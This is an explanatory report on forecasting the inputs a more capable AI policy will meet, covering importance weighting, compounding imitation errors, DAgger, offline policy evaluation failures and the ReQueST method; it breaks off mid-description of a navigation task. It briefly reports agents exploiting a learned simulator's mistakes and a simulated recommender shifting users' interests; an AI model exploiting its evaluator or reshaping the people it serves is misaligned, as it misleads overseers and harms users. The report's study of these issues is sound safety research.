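# Predicting the inputs a more capable AI policy will meet before that policy exists

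## Why a system's inputs depend on how capable it is

The inputs an AI system receives depend partly on what it does. A program that plays a platform game badly encounters the first screen over and over, while a better program gets to the later levels. A coding assistant that cannot get a project to compile never reaches the test failures that come after compilation. So a stronger version of a system will meet situations that the weaker one seldom or never reached, and it may behave badly in some of them.

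A good test of the stronger version uses the inputs it will meet in use, but its own behaviour helps to produce those inputs, so the only sure way to collect a fair sample is to run it. This is no problem in a video game, where a developer can run the new program a million times and record the inputs. It is an obstacle when training has not finished, when a single mistake could injure someone, or when the inputs come from people who will only turn up after release. Developers then have to estimate the inputs by other means.

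### Policies, states and visits

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard definitions. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its next action from its current input. A state is the situation the policy faces at one step. A rollout is one run of the policy in its environment, recorded step by step.

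The same terms apply to a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023), the first state is the user's query, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old text with that token appended. Halfway through a long answer, then, much of the model's input is its own writing. In a conversation with several turns, the input also includes the user's replies, which respond to what the model wrote.

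Levine and colleagues write the probability of a rollout as a product, which in slightly simplified notation is

Pr(rollout) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here d₀ is how often each starting state comes up, π(a|s) is the chance that the policy picks action a in state s, and P is the chance that the environment responds with a particular next state. The system determines only the π factors, but these affect everything that comes later, because a policy can reach a late state only through earlier ones. The visitation distribution, d^π, is how often policy π visits each state. Changing π changes d^π, even if the starting states and the environment stay the same.

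Estimating future inputs involves two policies. The behaviour policy, usually the weaker one, produced the available data. The target policy is the one whose future inputs or performance a developer wants to know. Data from the target policy are on-policy, and data from any other policy are off-policy. The problem with off-policy data is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a component was built or tested on and those it later receives. The component can be the policy itself or something that monitors or evaluates it, such as a safety filter or a reward model (a network trained on human judgements to score a policy's behaviour).

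### Three stand-ins

The crudest substitute for on-policy data is data from random behaviour, which is sometimes good enough. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rollouts of a car-racing game played with random controls, and trained a predictive model of the game on them. A controller with 867 parameters, given that model's features, then averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. Random driving was presumably enough because a bend looks much the same however clumsily the car arrives at it. Ha and Schmidhuber expected it to fall short in harder environments, where an agent can reach some parts of the world only after learning to navigate, and they proposed alternating between collecting data with the current agent and retraining. They also found that an agent trained inside a learned simulator could exploit the simulator's mistakes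 in states far from the training data. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) similarly supports going beyond random data. It describes an agent that seeks out the situations where a learned simulator is most uncertain, and fine-tuning on that agent's data improved the simulator much more than training on a random agent's data alone.

Earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its training, are a closer substitute. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (Islam, Teru and colleagues, 2019) tested how quickly data from earlier policies become outdated by forbidding a learner in simulated control tasks to use any experience less than a set number of episodes old. The longer the delay, the worse the learner did. Keeping only the newest episodes was often useful, though the results also suggested that a learner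 needs enough variety to cover the states. This evidence concerns training rather than forecasting, so it bears on the question only indirectly, but both involve the same mismatch between old states and new ones.

For a chatbot already in use, the log of conversations with its predecessor is the natural stand-in for the inputs a new model will meet. A developer can cut a logged conversation after a user message and have the candidate model (trained but not yet released) reply to this prefix. The logs contain messages from real people, which a random policy can't provide, but the predecessor wrote the assistant's earlier turns.

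### Wrong frequencies and missing states

A stand-in may contain a state too often or too seldom, or it may not contain the state at all. The first fault has a textbook remedy. Give each state s an importance weight, the target policy's frequency for the state divided by the behaviour policy's:

w(s) = d^target(s) / d^behaviour(s)

Then for any quantity f that depends on the state (say, f = 1 where the target policy would do something harmful and 0 elsewhere),

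E_target[f] = E_behaviour[w·f]

The left side is the average of f over the states the target policy visits, and the right side is an average over the states in the data. They are equal because the right side multiplies each state's frequency under the behaviour policy by a fraction with that same frequency in the denominator, so the frequencies cancel. They cancel only if the frequency is not zero, so the behaviour policy must have some chance of reaching every state that the target policy can reach. This is called the coverage condition. Machado, in lecture slides on reinforcement learning, states it in terms of actions. In each state, the behaviour policy must have a probability above zero of taking any action that the target policy might take there.

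A made-up game shows how large a correction the weights must make. An episode has ten steps with two possible moves each, and one wrong move ends the episode. A random policy is right half the time at each step, so it gets through all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes. A target policy that is right 90% of the time at each step gets through all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

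| Policy that collects the data | Right at each step | Episodes that reach the end | Weight on the end state for the 90% policy | Chance that 1,000 episodes never reach the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 50% | 0.1% | 357 | 38% |
| Partly trained | 70% | 2.8% | 12 | below one in a trillion |
| Target | 90% | 35% | 1 | practically nil |

If a developer uses 1,000 episodes from the random policy to estimate how often the 90% policy will finish, each finished episode adds 357/1,000, or about 0.36, to the estimate. The estimate is 0 with no finished episodes, 0.36 with one, which is nearly right, 0.71 with two, and 1.07 with three, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, as the identity guarantees, but the developer has only one dataset. With 1,000 episodes from the 70% policy, the estimate is typically within 0.06 or 0.07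 of the truth. Doubling the game to twenty steps makes the random data useless, because the target policy still finishes 12% of the time while the random one finishes about once in a million episodes.

The weight of 357 is the product of ten factors of 1.8, because each right move is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely under the target policy. Levine and colleagues identify such products as the main weakness of the method, because their variance can grow without limit over long rollouts. Rescaling the weights to sum to one reduces the variance but introduces some bias, and in many practical problems the variance is still too large. Estimating the ratio of state frequencies directly avoids the product, but computing that ratio exactly is generally intractable.

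Computing the weights also requires the target policy to exist already. The d₀ and P factors cancel in the ratio of two rollout probabilities, so a developer doesn't need a model of the environment, but does need the probability that each policy takes each recorded action. The target policy's probabilities have to come from the policy itself, so for a system still to be trained, a developer can only guess at the weights.

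Reweighting cannot replace states that are missing from the logs. If the behaviour policy always makes the wrong move at step six, its logs contain nothing from step seven onwards, so there is no data from those steps to reweight. The table shows a milder case of the same problem, in which the random policy satisfies the coverage condition but 38% of its datasets contain no finished episode. In such a dataset, every term in the average is zero, so the estimate and its apparent margin of error are both exactly zero, and nothing in the data would warn the developer. Filling the gap requires an assumption about the unseen states or a better way of collecting data.

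### How small errors compound

Shifts of this kind can hurt performance even when the policy under study very closely copies the one that produced the data. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of the expert at work. The usual method is supervised learning, which trains the program to pick the expert's action in each state the expert met. Suppose the program errs with probability e per step on those states. If it kept meeting states like them, it would make about T·e errors over a run of T steps.

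Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected number of mistakes can instead grow with the square of T. At each of the T steps, the program has a chance e of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the road, where its training doesn't cover what to do and its error rate may exceed e. In the worst case, it errs at every remaining step, making up to T mistakes in total. Since this can start at any of the T steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most T²·e. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed at e throughout.

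The ceiling is a worst case, and how close a real system comes to it depends on whether it can recover. Still, no general argument can remove the square. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before and, in use, has to read its own predictions. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same T and e, which is 47 times the naive figure. (Estimates of a policy's long-run value can go wrong in a related way, when each estimate builds on the next.)

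### DAgger

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed in the same paper collecting labels in the states the learner itself reaches, a method they named DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In its simplest form, the expert first acts alone, and a policy learns from those recordings. The learned policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reached with the correct action. The developer adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best on validation.

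A racing experiment shows why DAgger helps. A simple controller learned to steer a kart from small images of a track that floats in space, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Training on more of a human expert's laps brought no improvement, because the laps were all alike and rarely included recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, adding one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the program that had only copied the expert kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the recordings had no examples of standing against a wall.

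On a third task, reading handwritten words letter by letter, the gain was smaller, with 85.5% of characters correct against 83.6% for ordinary supervised training. In this task, the program's earlier output affects only one part of its input, the guess at the previous letter. The size of the problem evidently depends on how much of the input comes from the policy's own output.

Under the theory behind DAgger, after a number of rounds that grows with T, at least one of the policies has a cost that grows like u·T·e. Here e is now an error rate on the states the policies themselves visited, and u is the extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. But if one mistake ruins the rest of the run, as in the ten-step game, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow like T²·e.

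DAgger also needs a policy to run. Ross and colleagues state that when an environment's dynamics are unknown and complex, a learner cannot compute its visitation distribution and can only sample it by acting. Each round therefore collects the states that the latest policy visits and uses them to train the next policy, whose states will be slightly different. This works as long as successive policies do not differ much. But a developer moving from one generation of a system to the next makes a single large change, and DAgger cannot collect the states the new system will visit until that system can be run.

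Even in DAgger, data from weak policies can be of little use. Ross and colleagues noted that the first few policies may visit states that stop mattering as the policy improves. In the Mario game, letting the expert share the controls in the early rounds slightly raised the average distance Mario travelled, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. They suspected that without the expert's help, the early data had too many pictures of Mario stuck in the same place.

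### When people change what they ask

So far, this report has treated the environment as fixed. The kart track stays the same when a better driver arrives, but people change what they ask of an assistant as it becomes more capable. Once an assistant can reliably fix a single function, some of its users will start giving it whole projects.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Other changes would happen anyway, as when a crash predictor trained on summer data is used in snow. The paper's main example is a news recommender, which can change both who its users are (moderate readers leave) and what a given user wants to read. In the paper's simulation, adding an outer training loop that repeatedly replaced the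 worst of several recommenders with a copy of the best made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation was designed to allow drift, so the amount of drift is little evidence about real readers. But the result does show that changing the training method, without changing the stated objective, can alter how much a system reshapes its own audience.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) labels each situation with two policies, the one that acts and the one to which the environment has adapted. This notation separates two effects of replacing an old system with a new one. At (old, old), the old system serves people accustomed to it. At (new, old), the new system acts, but people still behave as they did with the old one. At (new, new), they have adjusted. The step from (old, old) to (new, old) is shift from the policy's own actions,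 which importance weights, coverage and DAgger all address. The weights cannot correct for the step to (new, new), because the environment's factors then differ between the numerator and denominator and do not cancel. Even with perfect logs and exact weights, a developer would be predicting the inputs at (new, old), which may differ from those the system meets after release.

Mandal and colleagues let the environment's responses and rewards vary with the policy but keep the distribution of starting states fixed. For a chatbot, the starting state is the user's first request, so this leaves out the place where a change in what people ask would appear first. The environment may also adjust gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models environments that depend on their own recent past as well as on the deployed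 policy. If users adjust this way, logs from the first weeks after a release come from people who are still partly accustomed to the previous model.

The two parts also differ in when a developer can observe them. Once the new policy exists, running it in a test environment reveals the states its own actions lead to. People will make some requests only because the new system can handle them, and the developer can't collect these until people have used it.

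## Estimating a strong policy's value from random and weaker data

A developer may want to know how well a new robot controller will perform before running it on a real robot, but may have only recordings of older controllers. Estimating the new controller's performance from those recordings is a problem in offline reinforcement learning, where all learning and evaluation rely on a fixed dataset. Performance depends on the states a policy reaches, so wrong predictions about the new controller's inputs lead to wrong estimates of its performance.

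In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested two standard estimation methods on datasets that mixed the target policy's own data with data from random or weaker policies. They made the test easy in several ways, most importantly by including a million samples from the target policy in every dataset. The estimates still got worse as they added data from the other policies, and in some cases became useless.

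### Fitted Q-iteration

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor below one, then

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s and follow π]

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-function, Q^π(s,a), is the same sum when the system first takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

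Q^π(s,a) = E[r + γ·Q^π(s′, π(s′))]

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy takes there. Fitted Q-iteration turns this equation into a procedure that uses recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

1. Start with an estimate of zero everywhere.
2. For each transition, compute a target, which is the recorded reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next state and the target policy's action there.
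3. Fit a new estimate to these targets by regression.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new estimate, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.

After n rounds, the estimate accounts for n steps of reward. Step 2 uses the actions the target policy would choose in recorded states, so the policy has to exist, but it doesn't have to run in the environment.

Wang and colleagues analysed the version in which the estimate is a weighted sum of features, Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ, where the features φ are numbers that describe a state and action, and θ holds the weights. They assumed that some θ* reproduces the target policy's Q-function exactly. Features that good and enough varied data would produce an accurate fit in ordinary supervised learning, but may not in fitted Q-iteration, because the targets in step 2 contain the previous round's errors.

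A lemma in the paper shows what happens to those errors. Let e_t be the error θ_t − θ* after round t, and let b be the new error that each round adds through sampling noise and regularisation (a small penalty that keeps the weights from getting too large). Then

e_t = γL·e_{t−1} + b, and therefore e_T = (γL)^T·e₀ + Σ (γL)^{t−1}·b, summed over t = 1 to T

The matrix L is the inverse of the average of φφᵀ, multiplied by the average of φφ′ᵀ, where φ′ is the features of the next state and the target policy's action there. Regularisation adds a small constant to the first average. Both averages are taken over the dataset, so L depends on which policy collected the data. The estimate settles near the truth if repeated multiplication by γL shrinks every error, but if it amplifies errors in some direction, they grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

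### A two-state example

Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There is only one action, every reward is zero and the discount is 0.9. Each state's estimated value is a weight θ times a single feature, which is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimates are θ and 2θ. The true values are both zero, so θ = 0 gives them exactly.

Both states lead to state 2, so every target is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ. To match it in state 1, the new θ would have to be 1.8 times the old one. To match it in state 2, the new θ would have to be 0.9 times the old one. Least-squares regression compromises with a weighted average. If a share p of the data comes from state 1, the weights are p for state 1 and 4(1−p) for state 2, because each share counts in proportion to the feature squared. This gives

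θ_new = θ_old · [1.8p + 0.9·4(1−p)] / [p + 4(1−p)] = θ_old · 0.9(4−2p)/(4−3p)

| Share of data from state 1 | Error multiplied each round by | Error after 50 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.924 | 2% of the initial error |
| 1/3 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 47 times the initial error |

A policy that starts in state 1 spends one step there and the rest in state 2. If later visits are discounted at the same rate as rewards, state 1 accounts for 10% of the policy's visits, so the first row corresponds to data from the target policy itself.

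In this example, adding accurate data can also do harm. If 10 of 100 transitions come from state 1, adding 80 more from that state raises its share p from 0.1 to 90/180 = 0.5, and the error then grows instead of shrinking. The new transitions give state 1 more weight in the regression, which worsens the fit for state 2, and the estimate for state 2 goes into every target in the next round. The data contain both states at any p between 0 and 1, so coverage doesn't prevent this. The error also grew in a noiseless simulation by Wang and colleagues with 100 random features, even though the data covered every direction of the feature space. The growth was exponential, but slower with 200 data points than with 100.

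Wang and colleagues show that either of two conditions prevents this growth. The first, policy completeness, means that the features can represent the next round's targets exactly, whatever the current estimate is. The example would satisfy this condition if each state had its own feature, because the regression could then match both targets and the error would shrink by a factor of 0.9 per round at any p. The second, low distribution shift, requires roughly that the average square of the features one step ahead under the target policy be at most 1/γ² times that of the features in the data, in every direction. In the example, this requires p to be below about 0.25, which is stricter than necessary. At a discount of 0.99, 1/γ² is only 1.02, so the data must already closely resemble the target policy's own.

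### Six simulated tasks

Neither condition is easy to verify for a neural network, so Wang and colleagues ran experiments on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. Two are small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). In the other four, a simulated body has to move forward (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d).

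For each task, the researchers trained a policy by letting it act, and used the final version as the target policy. The features were the outputs of the last hidden layer of the value network from the same training run, so they suited both the task and the policy and should have been able to represent the target policy's values well. The researchers started with a million samples from the target policy, then added either 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples of random behaviour, or a million samples from one of four weaker policies, which were earlier checkpoints from the same run.

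They repeated the whole process five times and measured the root-mean-square error over 100 states that the target policy reaches. They also tried five strengths of regularisation and reported results for the one with the smallest true error, which a developer without access to the environment could not identify.

In the plots for fitted Q-iteration, the estimates generally got worse as the amount of random data increased. Exact figures are available for the other method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves directly for the estimate that another round of fitted Q-iteration would leave unchanged.

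| Task | Average true value | LSTD error, target data only | With 0.5M random samples | With 1M | With 2M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 412 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

Two million random samples raised the error almost eightfold on Hopper and fivefold on Walker2d, but only by about half on HalfCheetah. The final errors range from 3.5% of the average value on HalfCheetah, which many developers could accept, to 20% on Walker2d.

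For the weaker policies, Wang and colleagues reported the errors of fitted Q-iteration, so these figures are not directly comparable with the LSTD ones. They compared each error with the true difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one, to see whether the estimate was precise enough to tell the two policies apart. Each cell below gives the error, then that difference.

| Task | Data from best checkpoint | Second | Third | Weakest |
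| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | >1,000 / 26.2 | >1,000 / 35.1 | >1,000 / 145.8 | >1,000 / 146.2 |
| CartPole | 6.6 / 4.2 | >1,000 / 7.0 | 9.2 / 8.1 | 15.1 / 12.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 35.5 / 118.3 | 36.5 / 166.3 | 36.8 / 346.1 | 86.3 / 482.8 |
| Hopper | 36.2 / −4.8 | 35.5 / −4.4 | 165.1 / 6.0 | >1,000 / 17.4 |
| MountainCar | 1.5 / 0.7 | 2.2 / 1.5 | 2.4 / 2.6 | >1,000 / 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 121.4 / 5.3 | >1,000 / 34.5 | 43.5 / 35.3 | >1,000 / 107.9 |

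The error was smaller than the difference in only 5 of the 24 cases, four of them on HalfCheetah. Some of the other cases were very hard tests. On Hopper, two of the supposedly weaker policies slightly outscored the target policy once rewards were discounted, and on MountainCar the differences were tiny. But 9 of the 24 errors were above 1,000, which is too large for the estimates to be useful. These included all four errors on Ant, where the average value is 412.

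The errors don't closely follow the gap in ability either. On CartPole, data from the second-best checkpoint led to an error above 1,000, while data from the weakest led to an error of 15. With five repetitions, one extreme estimate can produce an error that large, so the exact ordering may be partly luck. Even so, a developer could not have assumed that data from a checkpoint almost as good as the target policy would be safe to add.

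This error came from the way the method combined good data with other data, not from the more capable policy reaching states that the data lacked. The target policy's own states were all well represented. Wang and colleagues point out that reweighting with the correct importance weights would have worked on these datasets, because at least 30% of the data came from the target policy. A developer whose new policy has never run would have no on-policy samples and would also have to deal with missing states.

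### Staying close to the data

Most offline reinforcement learning methods try to find a better policy than the one that produced the data. To do this, fitted Q-iteration replaces the target policy's action in step 2 with whichever action has the highest estimated value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this maximum includes actions that never appear in the data. If the estimate for one of them is too high, the procedure selects it and carries the error into the next round's targets.

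A common response is to keep the new policy near the data. A simple version draws several candidate actions from a copy of the behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Others subtract a penalty that increases with the distance between the two policies. These constraints keep the new policy's inputs close to the recorded ones, but they also limit how much it can change and improve. They are therefore of little use for forecasting the inputs a much stronger policy will meet.

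Pessimistic methods instead lower the estimated value of actions that have little support in the data. The policy can still choose such an action if its apparent benefit exceeds the deduction. However, a good action that nobody has tried may look bad, and because the estimates are deliberately low, they aren't forecasts of what will happen. The size of the deduction should depend on how uncertain the estimate is. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues note in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) that this uncertainty is very hard to quantify for neural networks. Wang and colleagues write that it isn't clear how to apply constraints or penalties to their own problem, because the target policy is already fixed.

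Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the value function of the behaviour policy, which produced the data, and then makes only one constrained improvement based on that estimate. The method never has to evaluate a policy that did not produce the data.

They compared this with repeated improvement on D4RL, a benchmark where a random policy scores roughly 0 and an expert roughly 100. On Hopper with data from a medium-quality policy, one step scored 83, several full rounds of evaluation and improvement scored 53, and continual small updates scored 54. All three versions used the same code and type of penalty. On HalfCheetah with random data, one step scored 7, while the other two scored 14 and 16.

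Distribution shift, which Wang and colleagues studied, causes part of the trouble with repeated policy improvement, and it gets worse as the policy moves away from the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues identified another cause, iterative error exploitation. Each new policy favours actions whose values are overestimated, and re-estimating those values from the same data preserves the overestimates, so the next policy relies on them even more. To separate the two causes, they trained new value estimates from scratch on fresh data from the behaviour policy. This removed the upward bias, but the squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the data.

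The one-step method values each action as if the old policy took over immediately afterwards, so it ignores what a better policy could do later. These values are a reasonable guide if the old policy is competent. A random policy, however, would fail to exploit a good position, so its value function gives little information about which positions a skilled successor could use. This may explain the method's poor scores with random data. Mixing in a small share of medium-quality data was enough for the one-step method to overtake the repeated methods.

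### Learning from another agent's data

In Wang and colleagues' lemma, errors grow because each round builds its targets from the previous round's estimates (bootstrapping). Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a related failure that occurs even without bootstrapping. They trained agents in pairs on Atari games. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same architecture but different starting weights, and learned from the same data in the same order without choosing any actions during training.

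The passive agent generally failed to learn properly from data that were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. When the researchers computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's network, the overestimation disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its root cause.

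In a stricter test, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from data that the frozen original continued to produce. Its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the researchers trained it by plain regression on the rewards that actually followed each action. Its estimates were accurate for actions common in the data but sometimes too high for rare ones. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate will pick some of these overestimated actions. Low error on the recorded data therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on that data will behave well.

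When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own experience, the gap shrank substantially, and with half it disappeared. These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose estimates went wrong even when a third or more of the data came from the target policy, but the two studies differ in important ways. Ostrovski and colleagues measured game scores, which can be good even if the value estimates are off. Their agent also kept collecting new data as it changed, so when it overrated an action, it soon tried that action and got data that corrected the estimate. A fixed dataset can't provide this correction, however much of it comes from the target policy.

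### Data collected to explore

When a developer can choose how to collect data, it may help to aim for variety. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* with a framework called ExORL. An agent first explores an environment without any reward, for example by seeking out states that a predictive model gets wrong. The researchers then label the recorded transitions with the reward for a particular task and train a policy on them offline. One dataset can serve several tasks, including ones nobody had in mind when it was collected.

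With these data, TD3, a standard algorithm with no safeguards for offline use, usually outperformed three methods designed for offline use. In the Walker environment, exploratory data led to scores that were on average 106% higher across four tasks than those from the data of an agent that had been learning to stand. On the tasks that agent had not trained for, a mixture of the two kinds of data with 25% exploratory data did nearly as well as exploratory data alone. Methods that keep the new policy near the data performed poorly on such mixtures, probably because the different behaviours give them no single sensible policy to stay close to.

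Collecting varied data has limits, though. When a simulated arm had to reach a target, random behaviour produced better data than any of the exploration methods, which had pushed the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward. On a HalfCheetah running task, the learned policies fell well short of the best possible, probably because the exploring agents had seldom reached the fast gaits that earn high rewards. An agent that explores without a goal may miss the states that only a skilled policy can reach, which are the ones a developer preparing for a stronger system most needs.

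Exploratory data helped in Yarats and colleagues' experiments, while random data hurt in Wang and colleagues', but the two studies tested different tasks. Yarats and colleagues trained a whole network to find a good policy and scored the policy's behaviour. Wang and colleagues held the features fixed and scored how accurately they could estimate one particular policy's value. Varied data can help a learner find better actions and still distort an estimate of the reward a given policy will earn. A developer may therefore want a varied dataset but should be careful about how an evaluation method weights it.

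### Results since 2021

Later work explained the instability more precisely and found a partial correction. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) proved that fitted Q-iteration, using linear features that can represent the true values, succeeds if every eigenvalue of γL, computed with unlimited data, is smaller than one in absolute value. If any is larger than one, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In the two-state example, γL is a single number, and this condition gives the boundary at p = 1/3.

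They also proved that LSTD works under weaker conditions, because it needs only a unique solution to the equation it solves. In the two-state example, LSTD gives the right answer at p = 0.5, where fitted Q-iteration diverges. It fails only at p = 1/3, where the equation reduces to θ = θ, which every value satisfies. Unlimited data would not help LSTD or a broad class of other linear methods there. Near p = 1/3, LSTD divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies noise in the data. This may be why LSTD also lost accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

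van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, corrected fitted Q-iteration by applying estimated importance weights to the transitions in the regression. In the two-state example with p = 0.5, the exact weights would cut state 1's share in the regression from 0.5 to 0.05, and the error would shrink by a factor of 0.91 per round instead of growing by 1.08. With exact weights, the method also remained stable in small test environments where the unweighted version diverged or converged slowly.

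The gain was smaller when the weights had to be learned. In a version of CartPole with 25,000 transitions per dataset, the average error fell from 6.0 to 5.1, and the estimate improved in 44 of 50 datasets. The shift was mild, since the weighted data were about as informative as 76% as many unweighted samples. Van der Laan and Kallus state that the method needs adequate coverage and reliable weights, and their guarantee does not cover standard neural networks.

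Large shifts still make a policy's value harder to estimate. *OTROPE* (2026), which develops an evaluation method for language models, includes a simulation with artificial data in which the estimates needed more labelled samples to settle when the shift was large. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error of an offline value estimate. The limit includes a term for the size of the shift that, unlike the term for sampling error, is not divided by the number of samples. The actual error may be smaller than the limit, but the limit does not guarantee that more data of the same kind would remove the error.

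Very large datasets have not solved offline policy learning either. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data, and many of them levelled off well below the best possible performance. The paper attributes this mainly to long horizons, which require a method to trace consequences over many steps, and shortening the horizon helped considerably. The two-state example suggests one reason, since at p = 0.5 an error roughly doubles over 10 rounds but grows 47-fold over 50.

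Shortening the horizon also discards information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from fixed-length segments can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even in simple environments with unlimited data. If a new controller's mistake causes a fall only after 200 steps, a 50-step evaluation can give stable estimates and still miss the fall.

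## Imagining dangerous states with a simulator learned from random behaviour

When the logs lack a state, a developer can try to generate it and ask a person to judge it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). ReQueST learns a simulator of the environment from random behaviour and uses it to generate hypothetical situations, which a user then labels. The labels train a reward model before any agent acts on it, so ideally the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous state without first entering it.

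ReQueST doesn't need an exact forecast of the states the future agent will visit, as long as the reward model scores the dangerous ones correctly. But the simulator has to be able to produce those states, and the random behaviour it learned from may never have reached them.

### How ReQueST works

Random policies first act in the training environment, with no user involved. From their rollouts, the developer trains a generative model, which estimates how plausible a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is:

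p(trajectory) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Unlike the probability of a rollout, this product has no factors for the policy, so it measures whether the environment would respond this way regardless of whether any particular agent would act this way.

The algorithm then generates trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four classifier networks, which differ only in their random starting weights, learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward for a step is the average of these rewards, weighted by the predicted probabilities. In one task, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe would score 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the agent would avoid it.

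In each round, the algorithm composes one trajectory for each of four objectives:

- high uncertainty, meaning that the classifiers disagree, so a label is likely to change their predictions
- high predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good
- low predicted reward, to add examples of unsafe states, which ordinary data seldom contain
- novelty, meaning distance from the trajectories already labelled, which helps early on, when the classifiers' disagreement is a poor guide

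The rounds continue until the user is satisfied with the reward model. The developer then deploys an agent that searches the simulator for the actions with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first one, and plans again. Queries with high predicted reward are the closest thing in ReQueST to a forecast of the new policy, because they come from much the same search that the agent will run. They let the user object to what the agent is likely to attempt before it does so.

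A constant, λ, sets the balance between information and realism. If J is the score on one of the four objectives, the algorithm looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(trajectory) + λ · log p(trajectory)

Suppose a plausible trajectory has J = 2 and log p = −10, while a stranger one has J = 5 and log p = −60. With λ = 0, the stranger one scores higher, 5 to 2. With λ = 0.1, the plausible one scores higher, 1 to −1. Reddy and colleagues use λ = ∞ to denote a stricter procedure, in which the algorithm chooses the actions and the simulator determines every state that follows.

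### A trap in the opposite corner

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using a program to simulate the user. In the navigation task, an agent moves around a unit square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The agent starts in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right at deployment, so it then has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

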